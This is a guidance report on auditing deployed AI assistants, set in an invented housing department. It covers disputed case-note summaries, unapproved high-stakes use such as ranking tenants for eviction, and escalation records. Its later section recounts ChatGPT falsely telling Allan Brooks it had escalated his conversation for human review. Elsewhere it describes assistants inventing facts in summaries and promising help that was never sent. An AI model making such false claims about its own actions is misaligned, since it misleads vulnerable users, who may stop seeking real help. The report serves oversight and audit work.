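| Wrongful refusals | Share of requests within the assistant's role that it refuses | 2.0%, up from 1.3% |
| Missed refusals | Share of test requests outside its role that it answers | 30%, up from 10% |

Completion time must include open requests, because an average of finished requests leaves out the slowest ones. No recurrences in 60 tests is a good result, but the true rate could be as high as about 5% (with no failures in *n* tests, the upper 95% limit is roughly 3/*n*). The three ignored stop requests need investigation however low the rate is, because in each case an inspector may have gone to the home of a tenant who had said no.

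## Summaries that the people concerned dispute

The invented housing department deletes transcripts after six months, but the assistant's summaries of them stay in the case file until the tenancy ends. Officers read a summary before they phone a tenant or set the priority of a repair, and they rarely go back to the conversation. If the assistant also keeps the summary in its memory, one wrong sentence can affect every later session. Tenants may never see a bad summary, so they may not get the chance to object to it as they could to a bad reply.

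Real housing officers may soon work this way. MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) describes a tool that the British housing ministry is developing with five councils. The tool transcribes conversations and drafts case notes for officers to review and edit.

### Five kinds of error

Suppose a tenant writes: "The heating has been off for three weeks and my daughter has asthma. My neighbour says she'd stop paying rent. I don't want to do that." A summary of this message can go wrong in at least five ways.

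| Error | Faulty summary | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Tenant reports a smell of gas." | Nobody mentioned gas |
| Omission | "Heating off for three weeks." | The daughter's asthma is missing |
| Changed emphasis | "Tenant discussed rent payments and also mentioned the heating." | The repair looks like an afterthought |
| Wrong attribution | "Tenant says she would stop paying rent." | The neighbour said it |
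| Unsupported inference | "Tenant is likely to fall into arrears." | Nothing in the message supports the prediction |

A reviewer can find inventions in a summary by looking for the source of each sentence. Omissions leave no sentence to look up, so the reviewer has to read the conversation first and list the facts that matter.

A change in emphasis may not be noticeable in any single summary. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in AI-generated descriptions of men than of women. When men and women had similar needs, the summaries were more likely to leave out the women's needs or describe them in milder terms. The housing department could test for this by changing only the tenant's name and sex in a saved conversation, generating 50 summaries of each version and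 comparing the two sets.

### Notes in medicine

Some of the most detailed field evidence comes from AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer doctors used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 5. The last column counts scores of 4 or 5.

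| Error | Definition | Share of drafts | Serious if uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination | Adds false information that nobody discussed | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Accidental inclusion | Misreports something from the visit, or attributes it to the wrong person | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | Includes or omits something in a way that could lead to unfair treatment | 1.1% | 0.6% |

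About two-thirds of the drafts raised no concerns, while 5.3% contained at least one serious error. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

The doctors judged their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later, so they could miss an omission if they had forgotten the same detail. Nobody asked the patients, and the study had no comparison with notes that doctors wrote themselves, which also contain errors.

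Doctors left 14.9% of the 960 notes in the scribe vendor's editing data unchanged. A doctor might leave a note alone because it is right or because they had no time to read it. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, which suggests that "a doctor reviewed this note" can mean very different things.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari and colleagues counted errors per sentence instead of per note, using 12,999 sentences that clinicians had checked. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the hallucinations significant, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. If a note has 30 sentences and the errors fall independently, a rate of 1.47% means that about 36% of notes will contain at least one hallucination.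 At least one author works for Tortus AI, which makes a scribe.

Summaries can also go wrong when a speaker changes their mind. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test in which Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one scripted consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and one scribe recorded that the splint had been applied. This is a single case, but an assistant could make the same error when summarizing a conversation with a tenant who mentions withholding rent and then rejects the idea.

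Errors have also reached real patients' records. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the patients' watchdog, Healthwatch England, found both kinds of error.

### Notes in social work

A wrong sentence in a social worker's file can affect whether a child stays at home. In the CELCIS webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff describes 39 interviews that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, conducted in England and Scotland. Most were with social workers who used AI transcription tools. One found that a draft mentioned signs of suicidal thoughts, which nobody had discussed, and removed the passage before filing the record. Other drafts named the wrong people, or included details about pets and the weather that obscured a child's distress over fights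 at home.

Some interviewees checked every line, which could cancel out the time saved, while others skimmed the draft for two minutes. None said that errors remained in their own records, but some had seen possible errors in their colleagues' work. This suggests that people are poor judges of what they have missed, or that careless people did not volunteer for interviews.

Bruff says it is hard to tell how often such errors occur, because councils mostly evaluate the tools by the time they save. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article on the same study, points out that a social worker may find a slight but persistent gender bias harder to spot than a plain mistake. Parker also acknowledges that the tools, if used responsibly, may write notes as good as an overstretched social worker's own, or better. The interviews can't show whether this is true, because the institute did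 not compare the notes with recordings.

### Answers about the news

The largest of these studies, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), concerns news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, conducted it with the BBC and other broadcasters in 18 countries. They put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

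They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Accuracy problems were significant in 20% of answers, meaning that the error could materially mislead a reader. Significant sourcing problems were more common, at 31%, and included claims the cited page did not support and answers with no sources. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while none of the other assistants exceeded 24%.

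The findings on direct quotations are the easiest to apply to case notes. Of 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had a significant problem with the quotations. Perplexity attributed an invented quotation to a trade union leader, and ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by one of his ministers. The housing department can easily catch altered quotations by using software to compare the words inside quotation marks with the transcript, but it still has to check who said them.

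The 45% is not an estimate for case notes, because the assistants had to search the web for material, whereas a case-note tool receives the conversation it summarises. The models are also old. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still using the 2025 figures when it called for regulation in July 2026.

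### OpenAI's safety summaries

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes "safety summaries", which carry information from one ChatGPT conversation to another. According to OpenAI, a specially trained model writes these short factual notes when earlier messages suggest that a user might harm themselves or someone else. ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited but unstated time.

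The summaries have a reasonable purpose, since a request can look harmless until someone reads it alongside an earlier conversation. In OpenAI's tests of risk across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries.

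Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI's announcement gives only the averages and doesn't identify who or what did the scoring. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, the factuality average could mean that about two-thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest 5, or that about a sixth scored 1 and the rest 5. The second possibility would be alarming in notes about whether someone is dangerous.

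The announcement also leaves open whether users can see, correct or delete these summaries. If users can't see them, someone with a false summary might notice only that ChatGPT had become oddly cautious. People in the EU and the UK have a legal right to ask a company for a copy of their personal data. That right should in principle cover these summaries, but few people will ask for one they don't know exists.

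### Why the dispute rate misleads

The dispute rate is the share of summaries that someone contests. It depends on who gets to read them as well as on how accurate they are:

dispute rate = *v* × [*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *a*]

Here *e* is the share of summaries with a material error, and *v* is the share that the people concerned see. *d* is the chance that someone who sees a wrong summary disputes it, and *a* is the chance that someone who sees an accurate summary disputes it. Suppose the housing department files 4,000 summaries a month, *e* is 10%, *d* is 30% and *a* is 1%.

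| | One tenant in five sees the summary | Every tenant sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a material error | 400 | 400 |
| Disputes about wrong summaries | 24 | 120 |
| Disputes about accurate summaries | 7 | 36 |
| Dispute rate | 0.8% | 3.9% |

The dispute rate rises fivefold although the summaries are no worse. A manager judged on that rate would have a reason to keep tenants from seeing their files.

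Tenants dispute accurate summaries because they regret what they wrote, because their circumstances have changed, or because a true sentence looks harsh in an official file. They also have little reason to report an error that helps them, such as a failure to mention arrears.

The department therefore needs random checks too. Each month officers take 200 summaries at random, read the full conversation behind each one, and only then look for the five kinds of error. If they find material errors in 20 of them, the true rate is probably between 7% and 15%. At ten minutes each, the checks take about 33 hours. If disputes rise but the error rate in these checks stays flat, more tenants are probably reading their summaries. If the error rate rises but disputes don't, tenants are either not seeing the errors or not recognising them.

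A summary that matches the conversation can still be wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated medical visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. Of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, the first scribe carried over 8 and the second carried over all 10. When a tenant has used an interpreter or translation software, the officer should ask the tenant whether the summary is right, because the transcript may contain the same mistake.

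The simplest safeguard is to show every tenant the summary before it enters the file and to name the officer who checked it. Knowing that someone checked it matters to people. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) gave English carers different versions of an invented care assessment. Meers said in the CELCIS webinar that ratings fell sharply on almost every measure of fairness when the scenario did not mention a social worker checking the AI's summary. When it did mention a check, carers rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes on transparency, but lower on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case.

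### The right to rectification

Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected "without undue delay". The UK has kept the same right in its own version of the law. The article also lets people complete a record that is misleadingly incomplete, for example by adding a statement of their own.

Under other articles, the organisation normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. While it checks a disputed fact, the person can ask it to restrict use of the data. If it corrects a summary it has already shared, it must tell each recipient, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

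The right does not require an organisation to accept the person's version. It applies most clearly to facts, such as whether a tenant made a threat. An officer's opinion that a tenant "seemed evasive" is harder to correct, which is a good reason to forbid the assistant from writing such sentences.

The United States has no general national equivalent, but federal health privacy rules let patients ask a provider to amend their medical records. The provider normally has 60 days to act, and if it refuses, the patient can add a statement of disagreement.

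### One disputed case note

The invented tenant with the broken heating writes to the assistant on 3 March. On 14 April, the tenant receives a warning letter about a threat to withhold rent. The tenant asks for the case file and, on 16 April, disputes two sentences in the summary: "Tenant threatened to withhold rent" and "Tenant missed the March payment". The department handles the dispute in five steps.

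1. Preserve the source and every version. An officer stops the automatic deletion of the transcript and saves the assistant's draft, the later edits and the log of who opened the summary. The assistant had drafted "Tenant may stop paying rent", and an officer had changed this to "Tenant threatened to withhold rent".
2. Mark the entry as contested. Both sentences now carry a visible warning wherever they appear. Until the review is over, officers may not rely on them and the software doesn't load them into the assistant's sessions.
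3. Have someone review it without knowing who wrote it. A reviewer from another team receives the transcript, the rent account and the summary, with no sign of whether a person or the assistant wrote each sentence. This makes it harder to excuse a colleague or to blame the machine by reflex. The reviewer finds that the neighbour suggested stopping the rent and the tenant rejected the idea. The rent account confirms the missed payment. The reviewer also notices that the summary leaves out the daughter's asthma, which the tenant had not raised in the dispute.
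4. Correct every copy. The log leads staff to the case file, the assistant's memory, a spreadsheet in the arrears team and a referral to an outside debt adviser. They correct the first three and send the adviser the new text. The sentence about the missed payment stays, with the tenant's statement beside it that the bank had made a mistake. The original summary moves to a restricted archive, so that the department can still explain why it sent the letter.
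5. Revisit the decisions that relied on it. A different officer withdraws the warning letter and moves the heating repair to the urgent list because of the asthma. The department still contacts the tenant about the March rent, since that part was true.

The tenant receives a written explanation on 30 April, two weeks after raising the dispute. Reviewers then read the other 40 recent summaries that mention withholding rent and find the same error in nine. The department adds a rule to the assistant's instructions that it must record who suggested an action and whether the tenant agreed to it. Before the change goes live, staff test the new instructions on those nine conversations. They also test them on 50 others in which the tenant did threaten to stop paying, to check that the assistant still reports real threats.

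## High-stakes use that nobody approved

The invented housing department's summaries are meant to help officers prepare for phone calls. An officer who has read hundreds of them may start using them to guess which tenants will lose their homes. The model and its instructions have not changed, and each summary may be accurate, but a mistake can now do far more harm because the officer is using the summaries for a different purpose.

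### How ordinary help turns into a decision

Sometimes the change starts with a tenant, who asks how to end a tenancy and then whether to leave a violent partner that night. It can also start with staff, as when an officer asks the assistant to shorten a case file, then to list the main concerns, and then, with no more effort, to say which of two families needs a home more.

New tools make further uses possible. Suppose the department connects the assistant to the rent accounts so that tenants can check their balances, and staff get the same permission. An officer can now ask for a list of everyone likely to face eviction, although whoever approved the connection was thinking only about balances.

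Researchers call unapproved use "shadow AI". *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes Silic and colleagues' definition: "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists operational decision support among the reported uses, along with more routine work such as drafting and summarising.

The department can check its own assistant's logs for misuse, but those logs don't cover an officer's personal ChatGPT account. Rao and colleagues report that staff who have an approved tool may still use a personal account for certain questions.

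### Asking about a serious matter

Tenants can legitimately ask the assistant about eviction, illness or debt. The department owes them an accurate answer and, where the role description requires it, a referral to a person. Monitoring should look for cases where someone with power over a tenant uses the assistant's answer to make a decision about them, because the tenant may never see that answer or be able to challenge it.

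| Message | Who acts on the answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant asks, "Can I be evicted for two months' arrears?" | The tenant | Serious question |
| An officer asks, "What notice period does our guidance give?" | The officer, after checking the guidance | Staff information |
| An officer asks, "Which of these 40 tenants should we take to court?" | The department | Decision about a person |

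Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer quoted in Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), describes a grey area between using a chatbot to improve general knowledge and using it to complete work. In such cases, a reviewer can ask whether a different answer from the chatbot would have changed the officer's decision. If the officer can't point to other evidence for the decision, the department should treat the chatbot's answer as part of the decision.

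### How common unapproved use is

The most detailed survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Among employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. About 44% had broken their employer's rules on AI, and 61% had avoided revealing their use of it. Two-thirds had relied on AI output without evaluating it, including 24% who said they did so only rarely.

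Such rule-breaking was most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%), followed by workplaces where a policy guided its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%). The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that bans may be ineffective. But staff have fewer rules to break where there is no policy, and some employers may have introduced a ban because staff were already misusing AI.

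Other surveys give very different figures, partly because they ask different questions. Deloitte surveyed 25,000 people in the UK, and almost one in ten had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. Thomson Reuters reports that 34% of professionals, and about 27% of those in government, use tools their organisation has not sanctioned, which may include tools the employer has no view on. Claims Journal cites a Microsoft figure of 71% for unauthorised use, but Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

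In a KPMG (2025) survey of 349 Canadian public servants, 48% used AI for work, and half of those users relied on public tools. In a New Zealand public service union's survey of 900 members, reported by NZ Herald, 94% said their use of AI was self-initiated, and only 12% of those using AI had received training. Self-initiated use may still be allowed, but an official inventory can easily miss it. In Digital.govt.nz's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, 70 New Zealand agencies reported 272 uses, but they could report only the uses they knew about.

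The public evidence on how often an AI answer decides what happens to someone consists mostly of single cases, and none of these figures measures it. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that an error in the force's intelligence on Maccabi Tel Aviv football supporters came from Microsoft Copilot. The intelligence mentioned an earlier match that had never taken place, and it was used to support a ban on the supporters attending a match in Birmingham. The force had other reasons for its advice, so the error may not have changed the outcome.

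### Finding it

The department starts with an approved-use list, because nobody can identify an unapproved use without one.

| Use | Status | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Answering tenants' questions about rent | Approved | Answers come from the department's guidance |
| Summarising one conversation for an officer | Approved | The tenant sees the summary and an officer checks it |
| Suggesting how urgent a repair is | Trial until 31 March | The officer sets a priority before seeing the suggestion |
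| Ranking tenants for housing, eviction or court action | Forbidden | No exceptions |

Each entry has to be specific. If the list simply allowed "summarising", an officer could argue that a ranking of 600 tenants was a kind of summary. The list should also record exceptions and when they end. According to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026), the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency used ChatGPT for work under a temporary exception to the agency's block. A monitoring team with no record of the exception would have taken this for a breach.

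Next, a judge model labels conversations by topic and consequence. Suppose 3,000 of the week's 50,000 conversations mention eviction, and in 20 of them an officer uses the assistant to make a decision. Flagging by topic alone would select all 3,000, and fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. If the department flags only conversations in which someone on a staff account asks for a score, ranking or recommendation about a named person, it might get 45 flags, 16 of them correct. Rao and colleagues note that usage records can't show what a user intended, so these labels rely on what someone typed and which account they used.

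Tool records are often clearer evidence of unapproved use. An officer preparing for a phone call opens one or two case records, so opening 60 in one conversation needs an explanation. The department can compare tool permissions with the approved-use list whenever it connects a new tool. A limit of five case records per conversation would prevent most rankings without affecting approved work.

The fourth check is on the case files. Software compares the reasons given for each decision with the assistant's logged replies and marks any shared run of 12 or more words, ignoring standard phrases from the guidance. Because this will miss paraphrases and anything copied from a personal account, supervisors also pick 30 decisions a month and ask the officer what evidence supports each reason.

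Personal accounts are the hardest to detect. Network records can show visits to ChatGPT from office computers, but according to David Black in Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, many British civil servants use it on their own phones. To find out about that use, a department has to ask its staff, who may not want to admit it.

One survey method gives them some protection. Each officer privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals nothing about any one officer, but the department can still estimate the true share, π, from the share of "yes" answers, λ:

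π = 2λ − 1

If 116 of 200 officers (58%) say yes to "Have you used a personal AI account to help decide a tenant's case?", the estimate is 16%. The coin makes this estimate much less precise, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 30%, compared with 11% to 21% if everyone answered a direct question honestly. The department could use the method only for this question and ask directly about everything else, including which tasks staff most want help with.

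### When a new purpose changes the law

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation takes on a provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that a system that was not high-risk becomes high-risk. The "intended purpose" is the use the original provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The rule also covers general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

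The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential public assistance, or to reduce or withdraw it. Its introductory text mentions housing assistance, so if the invented department were in the EU, a ranking that affected who kept social housing would probably be high-risk. The Act exempts some minor preparatory tasks, but not when the system profiles people, and ranking tenants by their circumstances is a form of profiling.

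A provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works, design it for human oversight and, before use, assess whether it complies with the law. The original provider normally has to help by providing information and technical access. It doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly ruled out high-risk use, so the department should check its contract for such a clause.

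The Act sets no threshold for how much informal use amounts to a change of purpose. One officer who breaks the rules once has probably not changed the purpose of the department's system, but a team that produces a ranking every month with its manager's knowledge might have. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so organisations need to check the current date.

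Data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they seriously affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A decision may therefore still count as automated even if an officer signs off on the ranking behind it.

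OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in housing and several other fields without human review. Anthropic's usage policy treats decisions about housing eligibility as high-risk. When the output goes directly to consumers, a qualified person must review it and the customer must disclose the use of AI. A customer that breaks these rules could lose access to the model, but the developer may never find out. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues said that many organisations do not monitor for violations of their terms.

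### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has a formal process for testing high-stakes uses. The state's AI office can adjust a state rule for one company and one product, initially for up to 12 months, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Under such an agreement, Nolla Health started a pilot in autumn 2026 in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne.

Oversight of Utah's AI prescribing pilot loosens in three stages. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* instead describes two independent physicians approving each prescription in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second, and monthly audits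 of at least 10% of cases in the third. Because these accounts differ, anyone copying the scheme should work from the signed agreement.

The office's other conditions are just as useful to a deployer:

- The system chooses only from approved creams and gels, and has to block or pass on patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected.
- It can move beyond the first stage only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its decisions and it has never missed a case that it should have stopped.
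- The company has to report any severe harm within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to human review.

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives the pilot's end date as 5 October 2027, so someone will have to make a case for continuing it.

The stages can't reveal rare faults. If the first 100 patients suffer no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 patients without one it could be as high as about 0.6%. Agreement with physicians is also a weak measure if they see the system's choice before making their own.

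Official approval has not ended the arguments in Utah. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's medical board sent a letter urging the AI office to suspend an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state has changed that pilot's terms, so Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines to reach the second phase, rather than 250 in total. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, questions whether the acne system also needs federal approval as a medical device, a requirement the state can't waive.

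### A ranking of tenants at risk of eviction

In the invented department, 600 tenants are behind with their rent, and officers can visit 60 a month. In May an officer asks the assistant to read all 600 case records and list the 60 tenants most likely to face eviction, so colleagues can offer help early. The list saves two days of work. In July someone in the legal team finds it in a shared folder and uses it to choose which tenants to take to court first.

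The department finds out in August, when it introduces the check on tool records and sees one conversation that opened 600 files. It then searches the case files and finds wording from the list in 14 court referrals. The legal team stops using the list that day, and a different officer reconsiders all 14 referrals without it.

The department also wants to know how well the ranking predicted evictions. It can't judge this from what happened after May, because the visits may have prevented evictions that the list predicted and the court referrals may have caused others. Staff therefore take the previous year's records for 600 tenants in arrears, remove everything written after 1 March, and test three ways of choosing 60 tenants. By September of that year, 60 of the 600 had lost their homes.

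| Method | Tenants chosen who lost their homes |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 6 on average |
| Longest time in arrears | 21 |
| The assistant's ranking | 24 |

The assistant's lead of three tenants could easily be chance. When staff run the ranking again on the same records, 13 of the 60 names change. The ranking also does badly for the 90 tenants who only phone or visit and so have no conversation summaries. Twelve of them lost their homes, but only one of those twelve was on the assistant's list.

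### Blocking or approving

A block is quick and protects tenants while the department investigates. But staff may keep using AI through personal accounts, where the department has no logs and tenants' details may end up with another company. David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Claims Journal, said organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". Bans are also harder on some people than others. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, some people whose employers banned AI used it secretly, partly because they feared being slower without it.

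Approval under conditions makes the use visible, so the department can measure it. But it takes staff time and may create the legal duties described above. It can also give a weak tool more authority, because officers may question a list less once the department has approved the tool that produced it.

The department could reasonably approve a use of the assistant if tenants can refuse the resulting action, mistakes are easy to reverse, and the assistant clearly does better than a simpler method. Using it to choose whom to take to court fails the first two conditions, so the department forbids that use and removes the permission to open hundreds of records at once. Using it to choose whom to visit meets the first two conditions, but the assistant doesn't clearly do better than a simpler method. The officers will instead choose by how long tenants have been in arrears, which they can explain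 to any tenant who asks.

The officer who made the list had a real problem, so the department also builds a simple report that sorts the rent accounts every month. If a later version of the assistant clearly beats that report on old records, the department will run a six-month trial. For the first 100 tenants, an officer will decide whether to visit before seeing the assistant's suggestion. For the next 400, officers will review every suggestion afterwards. They will then review a weekly sample that always includes some tenants the assistant left off the list.

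## Escalations that are unexplained, missing or falsely promised

Escalation means passing a matter from the assistant to someone with more authority, such as a staff member, a relative or the police. The invented housing assistant must let people handle any matter in which someone may be in danger, but this rule protects a tenant only if the matter reaches a person who acts on it. A missing escalation is easy to overlook because an officer who never receives a case doesn't know that anything is wrong.

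### The chain and its records

Suppose a tenant writes late one evening that a violent former partner is outside the door. The assistant gives the emergency number at once because any review takes time. The case then goes through six steps, each of which has to leave a record.

| Step | In this case | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The tenant's message | The exact words, the time and the assistant's version |
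| Automated flag | A classifier marks the message as possible violence | The rule that applied, the score, the threshold and the classifier's version |
| Human review | The duty officer reads the conversation | Who read it, when, and how much of it they saw |
| Decision | The officer decides to call the police | The criterion, the reason, and any colleague's advice to the contrary |
| Outside notice | The police receive the address and the threat | What the officer sent, to whom, and confirmation that it arrived |
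| Follow-up | An officer rings the tenant the next day | What happened, and whether the tenant is safe |

An officer who decides to do nothing has to leave the same record. Otherwise an auditor can examine only the cases that went forward.

Four kinds of failure need different checks:

- **No recorded reason.** The police visit a tenant, and nobody can say which message or rule led to the call. Software can find these cases by searching for empty fields.
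- **No escalation when one was due.** The tenant's message gets a polite reply about changing locks. Staff have to look for these among the conversations that nobody escalated.
- **A promised escalation that never happened.** The assistant writes that an officer is on the way but has contacted nobody. Comparing its promises with the tool records will reveal this.
- **An unexplained change in the rate.** Escalations double although the rules and the tenants' problems are the same. Each case may look reasonable, so staff have to compare whole months.

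### OpenAI's published process

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a similar chain for ChatGPT. Automated systems, including classifiers, reasoning models and lists of blocked terms, flag conversations or accounts. Trained reviewers then read the flagged material in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. Users can appeal against a ban.

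Whom the company may tell depends on the kind of danger:

| Concern | Who may hear of it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Violence against others | The police | The conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk |
| A teenager in acute distress | Parents who have linked their account to the teenager's | The system and trained reviewers detect possible signs |
| An adult who may need support | A contact the user has chosen | OpenAI described this feature in April 2026 as coming soon |

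Parents receive an email, text message or app notification with only the information they need to keep the teenager safe, and they can't read the conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A news report from later that year, *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, mentions a possible exception if a teenager's life is in imminent danger and the company can't reach a parent.

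Alerts to parents can also fail. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found such a failure. Parents can't complain about a missing alert if they never knew it was due, so the best check is to run scripted conversations on test accounts and see whether the alert arrives.

Little is public about how many cases OpenAI's reviewers can handle. The August 2025 post mentions a "small team", and the April 2026 post gives neither the number of reviewers nor their response times. The summary of the Pulitzer Center's journalistic investigation *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with millions of messages. Even if OpenAI flagged only one in 100,000 of its 900 million weekly users and each review took 15 minutes, it would need about 60 full-time reviewers.

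OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown. Outsiders would need to know how many cases reviewers considered and what the police found to judge whether 200 was too many or too few. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page also lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but these are government requests for data, not referrals by OpenAI to the police.

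### What ChatGPT promised Allan Brooks

In May 2025 ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian father, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed the conversations with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). The conversations run to more than a million words.

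When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT assured him that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later it added that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

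ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not start a human review or check whether an automatic system had flagged a conversation. The conversation may not have been flagged at all. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence at the time, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

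Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the transcripts. The reply gave instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. When he asked for the matter to go to the safety or legal team, he received general advice about chatbots' mistakes. He wrote a third time in more detail, but again saw no sign that anyone with authority had read his report.

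This one case doesn't show how often ChatGPT makes such promises. But Adler notes that another distressed user, who died in an encounter with the police in April 2025, had believed ChatGPT was passing messages to OpenAI's executives. A false promise can be worse than a refusal, because someone who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it.

Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. As with deletions, the housing department's software should send the confirmation once the duty officer's system has accepted the case. The department can then search each day for replies such as "I've told the duty officer" and match them with the tool records. If 130 replies in a month contain such a claim and 118 have a matching record, 12 tenants may be waiting for a call that nobody plans to make. An officer should ring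 them the same day.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were the attacker's mother and 11-year-old brother, and five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. The attacker also died.

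OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT eight months earlier. According to a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account, and people reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the attacker's name became public, the company found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

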